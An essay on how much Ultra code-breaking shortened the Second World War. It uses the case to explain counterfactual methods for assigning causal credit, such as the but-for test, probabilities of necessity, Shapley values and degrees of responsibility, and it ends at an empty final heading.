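# Was It Decisive? Testing Claims That One Technology or Intelligence Source Changed History

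## What code-breaking gave the Allies, and what is claimed for it

Ultra was the Allied name for intelligence obtained by decrypting the more important enemy ciphers of the Second World War. The British produced most of it at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, where the staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 by the start of 1944. The work stayed secret until 1974, and historians and veterans have disagreed since then about how much difference it made.

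Winston Churchill is said to have remarked that the Allies won the war thanks to Ultra. The American historian Harold Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, contrasted this with the opinion of David Kahn, a historian of codes, who called intelligence a "secondary factor" and credited manpower, industry and better leadership. Harry Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, rejected both views. He argued that Ultra could not have won the war by itself, because Britain survived until June 1941 with little benefit from it, and the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives with none that he knew of. He was equally firm that Ultra was not marginal. He thought it shortened the war, and in a Cambridge talk with the same title, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1993) estimated that it did so by two to four years.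 Hinsley had worked at Bletchley through the war and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, so few people knew the records as well, but he was also judging the work of his own colleagues.

More recently John Ferris, who wrote an official history of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has lowered the estimate again. In the BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*, he called Bletchley "not the war winner that a lot of Brits think it is". He accepted that it hastened victory, though not necessarily by as much as earlier estimates held. Kahn, Hinsley and Ferris agree more than their language suggests. Kahn and Hinsley both thought the Allies would have won anyway, so they differ over how long victory would have taken and what it would have cost.

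### From radio signal to commander

Enigma was a cipher machine that used a set of rotors to replace each letter of a message with another. To turn the text back into German, the receiving operator needed the same machine with the same settings. The Germans expected some machines to be captured, so they relied on the settings for security. They changed these every day, and each network (an air force command, the U-boats, the railways, the secret service) had its own series of settings, called a key. At one point about fifty keys were in use simultaneously. Bletchley therefore had to break each key separately and start again at midnight, and it could be reading one key's messages easily while still unable to read another's.

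Wireless operators at listening posts took down the enciphered Morse. They sent it to Bletchley by teleprinter or motorcycle despatch rider, according to *The 'Y' Intercept Stations*. Code-breakers there usually started with a crib, a scrap of text that they guessed the message must contain. Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, gives the example of weather reports that regularly opened with the German for "from weather station Boulogne". Staff lined the guess up against the intercepted letters, and electro-mechanical machines called bombes worked through the possible settings, eliminating those that could not have produced the match. Hinsley recalled that, except on the air force keys, the bombes could not get started until the British had also captured German cipher material. Once the code-breakers found a setting, they could read every other message on that key for the rest of the day as soon as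 it came in.

Before a decrypt was useful, staff had to translate it, compare it with an index of earlier messages, add notes and decide who should have it. Naval decrypts went to the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre in London, which worked out how to respond. Special liaison units delivered decrypts to commanders in the field, in a single copy that the commanders had to hand back for destruction. As a result, Deutsch pointed out, the files of armies and army groups contain no Ultra.

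Delay could make a decrypted message useless. Code-breakers did not solve the setting for one message of 26 October 1939 until 17 January 1940, when it must have been of little use. By June 1944, interception, decryption and translation could together take as little as two and a half hours, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Bletchley Park and D-Day*. Deutsch put the useful limit for naval traffic at a day or two; after a week, a solution was probably worthless.

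Ultra also covered machines other than Enigma. Bletchley gave the name Fish to a family of German teleprinter ciphers, which carried messages between Berlin and the headquarters of armies and army groups. These were harder to break than Enigma, and the British built Colossus, an early electronic computer, to attack them. They usually read Fish messages about a week late. The delay mattered less than it would have with Enigma, because discussions between Berlin and a field marshal about what to do next stayed useful longer than orders for the next morning. The Italian navy's C-38, a much simpler machine, protected messages about supply ships bound for North Africa. Bletchley was reading it by the end of June 1941, and the monthly total of decrypts rose from 600 that July to 4,000 a year later. Bletchley could not break the old-fashioned book ciphers that the Italian forces brought in during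 1940.

### What the Allies could read, and when

| Date | Change in access |
|---|---|
| Spring 1940 | Bletchley begins to read German air force keys regularly. |
| June 1941 | Bletchley breaks naval Enigma, with the help of captured material, and the Italian C-38. |
| February 1942 | The Atlantic U-boats adopt a new key, which the British call Shark, on a four-rotor machine. The Allies cannot read it. |
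| December 1942 | Bletchley breaks Shark. |
| Mid-September 1943 | From here to the end of the war, the Allies read every day's Atlantic U-boat traffic. |
| 1974 | F. W. Winterbotham's book *The Ultra Secret* tells the public. |

Access to decrypts was more gradual and partial than the dates suggest. For most of the first year of air force decrypts, British forces lacked the secure communications and the experience to put them to practical use. The 1942 blackout was not quite total, because the U-boats still used an older, readable key to signal their departures and returns. After the Allies regained access in December 1942, they read the traffic only intermittently. The US Navy's internal history, which Bray (1994) edited as *Ultra in the Atlantic*, gives a day-by-day count for the American code-breakers. Of the 289 days up to mid-September 1943, they eventually read the traffic of 233.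 They read 127 of those within five days and only 61 within two. By the standard of usefulness that Deutsch suggested, the Allies lacked timely decrypts on most days of the period when they are usually said to have had Ultra back.

The last date in the table matters because historians had written the standard accounts of the war years before Ultra became public. They either did not know about Ultra or could not mention it, so they credited its effects to other causes. Winterbotham, an air force officer who had organised the distribution of Ultra, wrote from memory and exaggerated, but his book brought the subject into the open, and the wartime records began to follow. According to Langhorne (2017), in *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*, Hinsley could discuss what Bletchley had achieved only after his official history began to appear in 1979.

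The British sometimes hid the role of code-breaking deliberately. When decrypts revealed the route of an Axis supply ship, British commanders in the Mediterranean first sent an aircraft or submarine to "find" it and signal the sighting, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. Anyone who later relied on those signals would have thought a patrol had found the ship by chance.

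### The U-boat war

Much of the argument about Ultra concerns the Atlantic. Britain depended on goods that came by sea, mainly from the Americas, and any Allied army landing in Europe would need the same sea lanes. The German navy's handbook for U-boat commanders stated that a country that lives by sea trade loses the war if it loses its shipping. U-boats sank about 2,750 merchant and passenger ships. In June 1942 alone, with some 60 to 65 boats in operation, they sank over 600,000 tons. With each ship, the Allies lost its cargo and every later cargo it would have carried.

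The Allies protected merchant ships by sailing them together in convoys, with warships as escorts. A U-boat had the great advantage of surprise, but it was poorly equipped to search for a convoy because it was slow, its lookouts could not see far, and it could stay under water only for a limited time. So the U-boat command, under Admiral Karl Dönitz, spread boats across the likely route in a patrol line, each at a stated interval from the next and all in place by a set hour. The boat that sighted the convoy shadowed it, reported to headquarters and sent out homing signals while the others closed in. These groups, known as wolf packs, did best in mid-ocean, beyond the reach of land-based aircraft.

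Dönitz's headquarters commanded the wolf packs from shore by radio, in remarkable detail, with no officer in command at sea. U-boats generally received their destinations after they had sailed. They reported when they had cleared the coast, gave their position and remaining fuel, and asked permission to depart from their orders. Bray's text describes this as operational bookkeeping by radio, and the Allies could follow it once they could read Shark. Oehlen calculates that about a third of the U-boat decrypts from December 1942 onwards contained specific positions, typically accurate to a square 11 kilometres across, whereas direction finding, which locates a transmitter from the bearing of its signal without reading the message, typically narrowed a boat's position to about 10,000 square miles.

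The Admiralty could use positions like these to steer a convoy around a U-boat patrol line, a practice known as evasive routing. The Allies did not commonly use decrypts to hunt U-boats until later, when they had enough escorts and aircraft.

Germany's naval code-breaking service, the B-Dienst, also read Allied convoy ciphers for long periods, so Dönitz could shift a patrol line to meet a convoy just as the Admiralty could move a convoy to avoid the line. Like the Allies, the B-Dienst often decrypted messages too late to use them. In the first twenty days of March 1943, it decrypted 175 messages to and from Atlantic convoys, ten of them in time to act on, according to a count that Deutsch took from the German historian Jürgen Rohwer.

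### Why every claim contains a counterfactual

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some fact had been different. "Ultra shortened the war" contains one, because it compares the war of 1939 to 1945 with a longer war that didn't happen. More modest claims about intelligence contain them too. Kahn argued that the Allies would still have won with the worst intelligence while the Germans had the best, which is as bold a counterfactual as any of Hinsley's. Even the claim that Ultra merely helped implies that things would have gone somewhat worse without it.

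Hinsley divided the problem in two. One part, Ultra's direct influence, is a matter for ordinary research into what a decrypt contained, when it arrived, what else the recipients knew, and what orders they then gave. Such research can settle a dispute. Deutsch, who wrote before most of the documents were public, thought Ultra might have been one of the deciding elements in the Battle of Britain in 1940. Hinsley, working from the records, found "no substance" in claims that it had been of value there.

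The effect of that influence on the course of the war is harder to establish. Hinsley's example was the second half of 1941, when the Admiralty used the newly readable naval Enigma to route convoys away from U-boats. Sinkings averaged 120,000 tons a month over those six months, down from 282,000 in the four months to the end of June. But no document records how saving those ships affected the war as a whole. Hinsley argued that to find out, historians have to work out how events would have gone without Ultra.

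The division is useful, but the line belongs in a slightly different place from where Hinsley drew it. An archive can establish that a decrypt reached London and that a convoy then changed course. The claim that sinkings fell because of such changes is already a counterfactual, since it implies that they would otherwise have stayed high. Bray's text credits the improvement that summer to evasive routing combined with the use of Iceland as a base for escorts and aircraft. Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean during those months. Hinsley credited Ultra with this too, because the decrypts had led to such heavy losses of Axis supply ships there. In 1992 he said that Ultra alone had made it possible to control the U-boats in late 1941, but in 1993 he said that it was the main reason for the reduction in losses. The second version is easier to defend,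 but it still needs an argument about how much the use of Iceland and the transfer of U-boats would have reduced losses on their own.

Hinsley called counterfactual history "a difficult exercise, not to say a dubious one", and mentioned as a warning the studies that imagine the United States without railways. He went ahead because he saw no other way to grasp what Ultra had meant. The speculation is easier to control if the questions that evidence can settle come before those that it cannot, which suggests an order of work:

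1. State the claim. "Without Ultra the Allies would have lost" and "without Ultra they would have won later" need different evidence, and both need some way of sharing credit with other causes.
2. Choose the world to compare with. Bletchley might never have broken Enigma at all, or it might only have failed to get back into Shark.
3. Look for substitutes, meaning whatever would have done some of the same work, such as direction finding or air reconnaissance.
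4. Follow particular decrypts from interception to a decision, and from the decision to a result.
5. Compare periods with and without the intelligence, and watch for confounders, which are other changes at the same time that could explain the difference.
6. Look for natural experiments, in which chance or some unrelated rule decided who had the intelligence and when.
7. Rerun the campaign in a model, to estimate what direct comparison cannot reach.
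8. Only then ask about the length or outcome of the whole war.

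## What "decisive" can mean, and how to share credit among causes

"Decisive" is a poor word for stating a claim because even careful historians use it in several senses, as Hinsley did in his 1992 lecture. He called Ultra's contribution to victory in the Atlantic decisive, apparently meaning that it was very large. He also applied the word to Britain's superiority of about five to one in tanks and in the air at Alamein, where the British defeated the Axis army in Egypt in the autumn of 1942. This suggests he meant that the superiority was enough to win with. He used the word to mean irreplaceable when he judged the decrypts available during the battle of Mareth in Tunisia "not decisive". They gave full details of the enemy's strength and dispositions, but field intelligence and air reconnaissance were providing adequate information anyway.

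Someone who calls a technology or a source decisive usually means one of four things:

1. Without it, the other side would have won.
2. Without it, the same side would have won later.
3. Without it, the same side would have won at greater cost.
4. Without it, one battle or campaign would have gone the other way.

A person can accept some of these and reject others. In the summer of 1942, Erwin Rommel was leading a German and Italian army into Egypt. Claude Auchinleck, the British commander in the Middle East, held at the time that without Ultra "Rommel would certainly have got through to Cairo". Hinsley agreed, and could do so while thinking that the Allies would have won the war anyway, because losing Cairo would not by itself have meant losing the war.

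Delay and casualties are easier to confuse, because commanders can often accept more of one to reduce the other. An army with poor intelligence may attack on the planned date and lose more men, or it may wait for more ships and aircraft and win with about the same losses. So even if casualties would have been no higher without the intelligence, it may still have brought victory sooner.

People can also easily confuse a claim about when something happened with a claim about whether it happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. If Ultra only changed the date of an Allied victory, then by the same reasoning it caused the victory to come early, and "Ultra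 won the war" is the wrong description, however large the effect was.

### Fixing the outcome, the date and the size

Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, asks anyone who makes a counterfactual claim to specify the change, the result, the path between them, and whether the result would follow certainly or only probably. His example is the claim that the First World War would not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in June 1914. "No war" could mean no world war or not even a local war between Austria and Serbia, either that summer or over the next several years. A critic who shows that a general war was likely by 1917 has refuted the claim that a world war would have been avoided for several years, but not the claim that it would have been avoided that summer.

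Auchinleck's remark also needs to be made testable. One testable version is that, without any decrypts from the end of May 1942, Rommel's army would probably have occupied Cairo by the end of that September. This version specifies an outcome (occupying the city, not just threatening it), a date, and the size of the effect. For a yes-or-no outcome, the size is a probability; for a claim about shipping, it would be a number of tons. Evidence could count against this version by showing that Rommel lacked the fuel to go further whatever the British knew, or that British patrols would have given the same warnings in time.

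The more exact wording also helps to sort Hinsley's evidence. He cited decrypts in which Rommel's headquarters asked for maps of the main Egyptian cities. The request shows that the Axis commanders expected to reach Cairo, but it has little bearing on whether Ultra stopped them. His analysis of how the British used decrypts during the June retreat and the July fighting addresses the claim directly.

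Anyone testing a claim should settle these details before looking at the evidence, because it is easy to weaken the claim afterwards. A writer who sets out to show that Ultra saved Britain from defeat, and finds only that it saved some convoys, can still call Ultra decisive and appear to have been right.

Levy recommends only a moderate amount of detail, however, because each added detail makes the imagined result less probable, as does each added step. If a chain of events has four links, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole chain is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. An argument that runs from a decrypt to a convoy, from the convoy to a stockpile, and from the stockpile to the date of an invasion can be plausible at every step and still probably wrong.

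Claims that something was enough to win should be tested separately from claims that it was necessary. Levy notes that "if x, then y" does not tell us what would happen without x, because some other factor might also have been enough for y. British superiority in tanks may have guaranteed victory at Alamein, but that would not show that a smaller force with the same intelligence would have lost.

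### The but-for test

The but-for test is the usual way to check whether something made a difference. One removes the supposed cause, keeps everything that did not depend on it, and asks whether the outcome would still have occurred. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a workplace discrimination case, the US Supreme Court described this as changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes. The court added that events often have several but-for causes. A car accident, for example, may have happened both because one driver ran a red light and because of something the other driver did.

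When people imagine history without the cause, they often fail to keep everything that did not depend on it. The enemy's plans up to that moment, the weather and the number of escorts stay the same, but reactions can change. If the Admiralty would have sent more aircraft to search for U-boats once it had no decrypts, those aircraft belong in the imagined world.

The but-for test counts far too many things as causes. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court gave the example of a cargo lost in a shipwreck. The loss would not have occurred but for the bad weather, but it also would not have occurred if nobody had decided to build the ship, or if the buyer had not bought the cargo. Passing the test therefore means little. For almost any Allied victory, Ultra is one of a very long list of but-for causes, most of which nobody would think to mention.

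The but-for test also leaves out some things that plainly are causes. In one of the court's examples, two hunters fire at the same moment and hit a hiker, and either bullet would have killed him instantly. He would still have died if one of them hadn't fired, so by that test neither hunter caused his death. This is called overdetermination, because each cause was enough to produce the outcome without the other. In another of the court's examples, twenty people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 could have done it. No one person's push was necessary or enough by itself, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody's pushing destroyed the bus.

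Pre-emption is a different difficulty, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. David Lewis, the philosopher who did most to develop the counterfactual theory of causation, discussed two assassins who aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing this, doesn't fire. The dictator would have died even without the first assassin, yet the first assassin killed him. In 1973 Lewis dealt with this by looking for a chain of steps, each dependent on the one before. The bullet's flight depended on the first assassin, and once the bullet was in flight, the death depended on it, because the second assassin had already given up.

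That solution fails if nothing stops the backup before the effect occurs. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. The breaking did not depend on Suzy's rock at any stage. Later philosophers therefore also hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock hit nothing, then remove Suzy's throw. The bottle now survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. If they instead remove Billy's throw and hold fixed the fact that Suzy's rock hit, the bottle still breaks.

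Intelligence often produces cases like this. Suppose a decrypt guides an aircraft to a supply ship at noon, and a routine patrol would have found and sunk the same ship at three o'clock. The decrypt explains how the British found the ship, but its only effect was to sink it three hours earlier. Historians describing how the war was fought will naturally, and rightly, credit the decrypt, but a claim that Ultra was decisive depends on how much difference the decrypts made.

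Chains of dependence can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose Dönitz orders a U-boat patrol line by radio, the British decrypt the order, the Admiralty diverts a convoy around the line, and the convoy arrives safely. Each step depended on the one before it. But nobody would credit Dönitz's order with the safe arrival, since the convoy would also have arrived if he had never sent the U-boats. A historian who shows that each step depended on the previous one still has to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the first step.

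Philosophers have not settled on a definition of causation that handles all these cases. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual accounts fail in principle, because the device they use to deal with overdetermination and pre-emption gives wrong answers elsewhere. Historians can work without such a definition, because the hard cases concern what counts as a cause, whereas all four claims about "decisive" concern what difference removing something would have made.

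### When the answer is a probability

Often nobody can say for certain what would have happened. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causal reasoning, has a measure for this called the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, describe it as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both the cause and the outcome did in fact occur. Let X be the cause and Y the outcome, and write Y₀ for what Y would have been if X had been absent. Then:

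PN = P(Y₀ = false | X = true, Y = true)

Suppose that 90 of every 100 convoys that sail with the help of decrypts get through without an attack, compared with 60 of every 100 that sail without them. If the two groups faced the same dangers, and if decrypts never led a convoy into an attack it would otherwise have avoided, then 60 of the 90 successful convoys would have got through without decrypts and 30 would not. The probability of necessity is therefore 30/90, or one third. The general formula under these conditions is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the ratio of the two success rates, here 90/60 or 1.5.

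The result depends on both conditions. If decrypts sometimes led a convoy into trouble, they must also have rescued more than 30 to produce the same totals. They could have endangered at most 10 convoys and rescued at most 40, so the probability of necessity would lie between 33 and 44 per cent. If the two groups faced different dangers, the figure needs a further, possibly large, correction. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to narrow such ranges when researchers know part of the causal structure.

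Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, which is how often adding the cause would have produced the outcome in cases where both were absent. In the convoy example, 40 of every 100 convoys without decrypts were attacked, and decrypts would have saved 30 of those 40, or 75 per cent. An admiral deciding whether to pay for code-breaking would care about this figure, while a historian studying a convoy that had decrypts and got through would want the one third.

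Courts have often required a risk to double before they hold someone responsible, which corresponds to a probability of necessity above one half. The decrypts don't meet that standard for any successful convoy in the example, because each would more likely than not have got through without them. Yet they saved 30 convoys in every 100. Someone who studied successful voyages one at a time, asking whether Ultra had probably made the difference, would answer no every time and miss a very large effect.

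For a whole war there is no group of 100 to count, so a probability of necessity can only be a judgement. It also depends heavily on the outcome chosen. In Hinsley's view, the probability that Ultra was necessary is close to zero for an Allied victory, but high for a victory by May 1945.

### Sharing credit: two worked examples

The but-for test examines one cause at a time, but people who argue about whether Ultra, radar or American industry won the war usually want to divide the credit among several. The obvious method is to credit each cause with the difference its removal would make. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes this as the value of the world with the contributor minus the value of the world without, and argues that it assigns credit wrongly when there are several contributors. Two simple cases show why.

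In the first, a convoy gets through if it has any two of three protections: decrypts, air cover and a strong escort. This convoy has all three. Removing any one changes nothing, because the other two are enough. So none of the protections gets credit, even though the convoy would have been lost with none of them.

In the second, an aircraft can sink a U-boat at night only if a decrypt brings it to the right area and its radar then finds the boat. If either is missing, the U-boat escapes, so each gets credit for the whole result and the total comes to 200 per cent.

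The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, always divides exactly 100 per cent. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), its original purpose was to find a fair division of a financial surplus that several producers had earned together. To calculate it, one adds the causes one at a time, notes how much each adds when it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. For a cause i among n causes:

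φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(Bᵢ with i) − v(Bᵢ)]

Here Bᵢ is the set of causes that come before cause i in a given order, and v gives the result that a set of causes would produce, which in these examples is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Three protections can be added in six orders. In each order, the first achieves nothing alone, the second completes a pair and saves the convoy, and the third adds nothing. Each protection comes second in two of the six orders, so each receives one third of the credit. The U-boat example has only two orders, and the cause added last makes the sinking possible, so the decrypt and the radar each receive half the credit.

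Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a different measure, the degree of responsibility. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question. Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, every vote for the winner is critical, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the winner gets all 11, five others would have to switch sides before any one vote became critical, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. For the convoy, one protection would have to be removed before the remaining two became critical, so each has a degree of 1/2. In the U-boat example, both causes are already critical, so each has a degree of 1.

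| Measure | Any two of three are enough, all three present | Two causes, both needed |
|---|---|---|
| But-for difference | 0 each, total 0 | 100% each, total 200% |
| Probability of necessity | 0 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 1/3 each, total 100% | 1/2 each, total 100% |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each, total 150% | 1 each, total 200% |

The same arithmetic applies when the result is an amount. If Ultra and radar together shortened the war by four years, and either alone would have shortened it by three, then removing either one would have lengthened the war by one year. Those two effects add up to only two of the four years, whereas the Shapley value credits each source with two years. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who heard "one year" from one historian and "two years" from another would think they disagreed about the war.

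### Why several things can each be indispensable

Serious writers can call Ultra, radar and American industry each indispensable to defeating the U-boats without contradicting one another. If the result needed all three, each claim is true. Hinsley thought the Allied offensive against the U-boats in 1943 would have been impossible without improved radar and direction finding for the escorts, aircraft to cover the mid-ocean gap, and groups of ships with aircraft carriers to hunt the U-boats. He said that Ultra, by making the most of these developments, ensured that the victory was complete. On a strict reading, he treats the equipment as necessary for the victory and Ultra as necessary for its scale.

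Claims about different causes start to contradict each other when someone treats "indispensable" as "most important". Levy warns against this even when the condition really was necessary. A team may lose a football game because of a dropped pass near the end, but also because of countless earlier plays, and the last event in a sequence is not always the most important. When several causes were all necessary, they all pass the but-for test, so the test cannot rank them.

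Causes can be ranked if their outcome is an amount, such as the length of a war. If losing American industry would have lengthened the war more than losing Ultra, industry mattered more in that sense. But the comparison does not show what share of the credit each cause deserves, and it holds only if each cause is removed while the other stays in place.

### What each measure hides

The but-for difference is usually the right measure for judging a claim about one source, because the claim is about how much would have changed without that source. But it hides redundancy, since a difference of zero may mean either that the source was useless or that it was one of several good sources that backed each other up. The degree of responsibility separates these two cases. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure how well a system tolerates faults. A degree of 1/3 means that two other parts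 would have to fail together before this one became essential.

The degree of responsibility is less useful for dividing credit. If 14 people are needed to push the bus and 20 do so, six would have to stop before any one of the rest became critical. Each of the 20 therefore has a degree of 1/7, and the degrees add up to nearly 300 per cent. The measure can also give equal scores to causes with unequal roles. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes a case in which player 3 can bring about a result with either player 1 or player 2. A degree based only on the size of the smallest group gives all three players one half, even though player 3 belongs to both groups. The Shapley value is based on every group. If an attack needs an aircraft and either a decrypt or a direction-finding report to guide it, the aircraft receives two thirds of the credit and the two sources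 one sixth each.

This looks like what people want when they ask who deserves the credit. As *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains, part of the appeal is that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of reasonable requirements. But the shares depend on how one lists the causes. If victory needed both Ultra and American industry, each receives one half. If one instead lists shipyards and aircraft factories as separate causes, both necessary, Ultra's share falls to one third, though nothing about the war has changed.

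Some results may also be impossible to divide among causes. In the insurance case, the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether cases of Covid-19 near a business had caused its losses, when the government had imposed restrictions because of cases all over the country. The insurers' lawyers wanted to weigh the local cases against the rest. The judges replied that weighing might be appropriate if part of the loss could be assigned to each group of cases, but this loss was indivisible, so the answer had to be all or nothing. They were interpreting contracts, but the same difficulty arises in history. Historians might be able to divide tons of shipping among causes, but it is much less clear what it would mean to credit one cause with a third of Britain's survival.

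The Shapley value also requires far more knowledge than the but-for test. A but-for claim about Ultra requires describing only one imagined world, though even that is hard. The Shapley value requires knowing the result of every possible combination of causes, which means eight combinations for three causes and 1,024 for ten. Only one of these combinations occurred. For Ultra, radar and American industry, the calculation needs an estimate of how Britain would have fared with none of the three, and no archive contains much evidence about that.

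## Choosing the world to compare with

The but-for test compares history with one imagined world, but "without Ultra" could describe several. Hinsley assumed that the Allies had none of the decrypts when he estimated that the war would have lasted two to four years longer. Someone else might use the phrase to mean that the Allies lacked only the U-boat decrypts. The two could agree on all the archival evidence and still give very different answers.

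At least five worlds fit the description:

| World | What the Allies still have | How the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| They never break Enigma | The Italian C-38, and possibly Fish | Decrypts no longer guide convoys, but the British can still find many of Rommel's supply ships |
| They never break naval Enigma | Every other cipher | Shipping losses rise, but the case that Ultra saved Egypt hardly changes |
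| They break each cipher a year late | The same ciphers, later | The effect ranges from small to total, depending on the campaign |
| They break Enigma, but Germany finds out and replaces it | Everything up to the discovery | Ultra's earlier successes remain, and the rest depends on the date |
| Neither side has any signals intelligence | Agents, prisoners, photographs and patrols | The Axis loses its code-breaking too, so the Allies lose less overall |

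Hinsley's estimate depends on more than naval Enigma. His argument starts in Egypt, where decrypts of Italian shipping messages and of German air force and army keys helped stop Rommel. It then moves to the Atlantic and finally to Normandy, where the Allies used several ciphers to locate German armoured divisions. If only the naval Enigma decrypts are missing, Rommel still loses his supplies and the Allies still clear North Africa in May 1943. Any delay to the invasion of France then has to come from lost shipping.

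The effect of assuming a year's delay in codebreaking depends on the dates involved. Bletchley read the Atlantic traffic with little delay from June 1941 to January 1942. If it had not broken naval Enigma until June 1942, the U-boats would already have moved to Shark, and the Allies would have lost the whole benefit of those eight months. They would have lost nothing more if Bletchley, with less experience, had still broken Shark that December. In North Africa, Bletchley began to read both main army keys within an average of 24 hours in the first week of June 1942. A year's delay would have pushed this past the end of the campaign there.

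The Germans could realistically have discovered that the Allies were reading their ciphers. The Italians warned them that this might be happening, and the Germans held inquiries. If they had found proof, they would have taken steps that Hinsley called "not easy but not impossible". But discovery in 1941 would have hurt the Allies far more than discovery in late 1944, because Ultra, in Hinsley's view, was never again as valuable after the Normandy campaign.

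If neither side had had signals intelligence, the British in the desert might well have done better from January to June 1942. In those months the Germans read the cipher of the US military attaché in Cairo, and Rommel's field intelligence was better than Britain's. Bletchley had lost the German army keys in December 1941. It recovered one in April, but until midway through the battle of Gazala it was reading that traffic at least a week late. Over the whole war the Allies were much more successful at code-breaking, so they would still have lost more than they gained if neither side had had it. But this comparison measures the advantage of one side's interception over the other's, which is not what most people mean by the value of Ultra.

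### Why historians need an imagined war

Fearon (1991) argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that anyone who explains a single event has little choice but to speculate about what did not happen, though the historian A. J. P. Taylor thought historians should never do so. The Second World War is one case, and its outcome had many possible causes. With fewer cases than causes, the facts alone cannot show which causes mattered. The researcher has to add cases, either real ones that resemble the first or an imagined one without the supposed cause. Real comparisons also depend on a counterfactual, because they work only if the other causes would have stayed the same when the one under study changed.

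An imagined case provides no frequencies to count, so its support has to come from facts about the period and from general principles, such as the assumption that commanders act sensibly on what they believe. Fearon did not promise that this would work, and he later limited how far forward in time it could be applied. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, quotes his view that causes should be close to their effects in time and "in some sense, spatially". Fearon had already noticed in 1991 that such a rule is difficult because nobody can say how much time between cause and effect is too much.

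By this standard, one can reasonably claim that decrypts saved a convoy in July 1941, but not that they made an invasion possible three years later. The limit seems too strict as a prohibition, since most people who ask about Ultra want to know how it affected the length of the war. It is more useful as a reminder to be less confident the further an argument gets from the original change.

### Tetlock and Belkin's six criteria

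In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (2020, first published in 1996), Tetlock and Belkin proposed six criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones. Most later lists of criteria start from theirs.

To make a clear comparison, the analyst has to specify the cause and the outcome, and change one cause at a time. This is difficult because the way a cause is removed can have effects of its own. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki (2020) imagines a breakfast without oatmeal. If nobody went to the shop, there is probably no bread either, but if the children ate the oatmeal, he can have bread instead. He solves this by removing the oatmeal in a way that does not affect the rest of the kitchen. Someone who imagines a war without decrypts likewise has to decide why Bletchley failed, preferably choosing a reason that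 would have changed little else.

Cotenability means that the principles connecting the cause to the outcome must be consistent with each other and with the imagined change. One well-known suggestion, that an America without railways would have invented the car sooner, violates this because whatever led to the car would probably have led to the railway too. Fearon considered cotenability the central test. One of his examples is the theory that the First World War happened because European leaders believed in striking first. Scott Sagan replied to this theory that purely defensive armies could not have protected their countries' allies, which might also have led to war.

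Hinsley's account of Egypt has this problem. He argued that Ultra probably kept Rommel out of Egypt at the end of 1941 and certainly did so in the summer of 1942. Both claims may be true, but the two benefits cannot simply be added. If Rommel had broken into Egypt in 1941, the battle of Gazala in May 1942 and the British retreat during which Ultra helped to stop him would probably not have happened.

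Historical consistency, also called the minimal-rewrite rule, requires a counterfactual to change as few well-established facts as possible. Levy adds a preference for changes that were likely to happen anyway. By this standard, a failed attempt to capture a German key list is a much better starting point than a German navy that never uses radio. Virmajoki objects that even a far-fetched change can reveal a real cause. He still accepts the rule as practical advice, because there are few real cases to compare with far-fetched worlds.

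Theoretical consistency requires the connecting principles to agree with established theory. The claim that an army without fuel cannot advance easily meets this test, but the claim that the better-informed side wins does not, because no accepted theory of war supports it. Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought would produce whatever counterfactuals suited it. Someone who believes that industry decides wars will imagine a slightly later Allied victory without Ultra, while someone impressed by the narrow margins in Normandy will imagine a much later one. Virmajoki suggests mapping the possible histories under each theory instead of choosing one. For Ultra, that would mean giving a range of dates for victory and stating which assumption produces each end of it.

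Statistical consistency applies the same requirement to numerical patterns. Hinsley repeated a calculation that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping in late 1941. He gave the figure in 1992 while discussing the second half of that year, but in 1993 he assigned it to the last four months. Spread over six months and added to actual losses of 120,000 tons a month, the saving implies that U-boats would otherwise have sunk about 370,000 tons a month. Spread over four, it implies nearly 500,000, if actual losses in those months were close to the average. The U-boat fleet was growing, so a rise of about a third from that spring's 282,000 tons a month is believable, but a rise of three quarters needs much more evidence.

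The last criterion, projectability, requires principles that lead to predictions about other real events. If the Admiralty could not avoid U-boats without decrypts, convoy losses should have risen when Shark became unreadable in 1942. Virmajoki points out that a prediction may fail because some other assumption is wrong. In this case, most of the U-boats spent the first months of the blackout off the American coast, so low losses on the convoy routes then would not show that the decrypts had been useless.

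### Plausible worlds and miracle worlds

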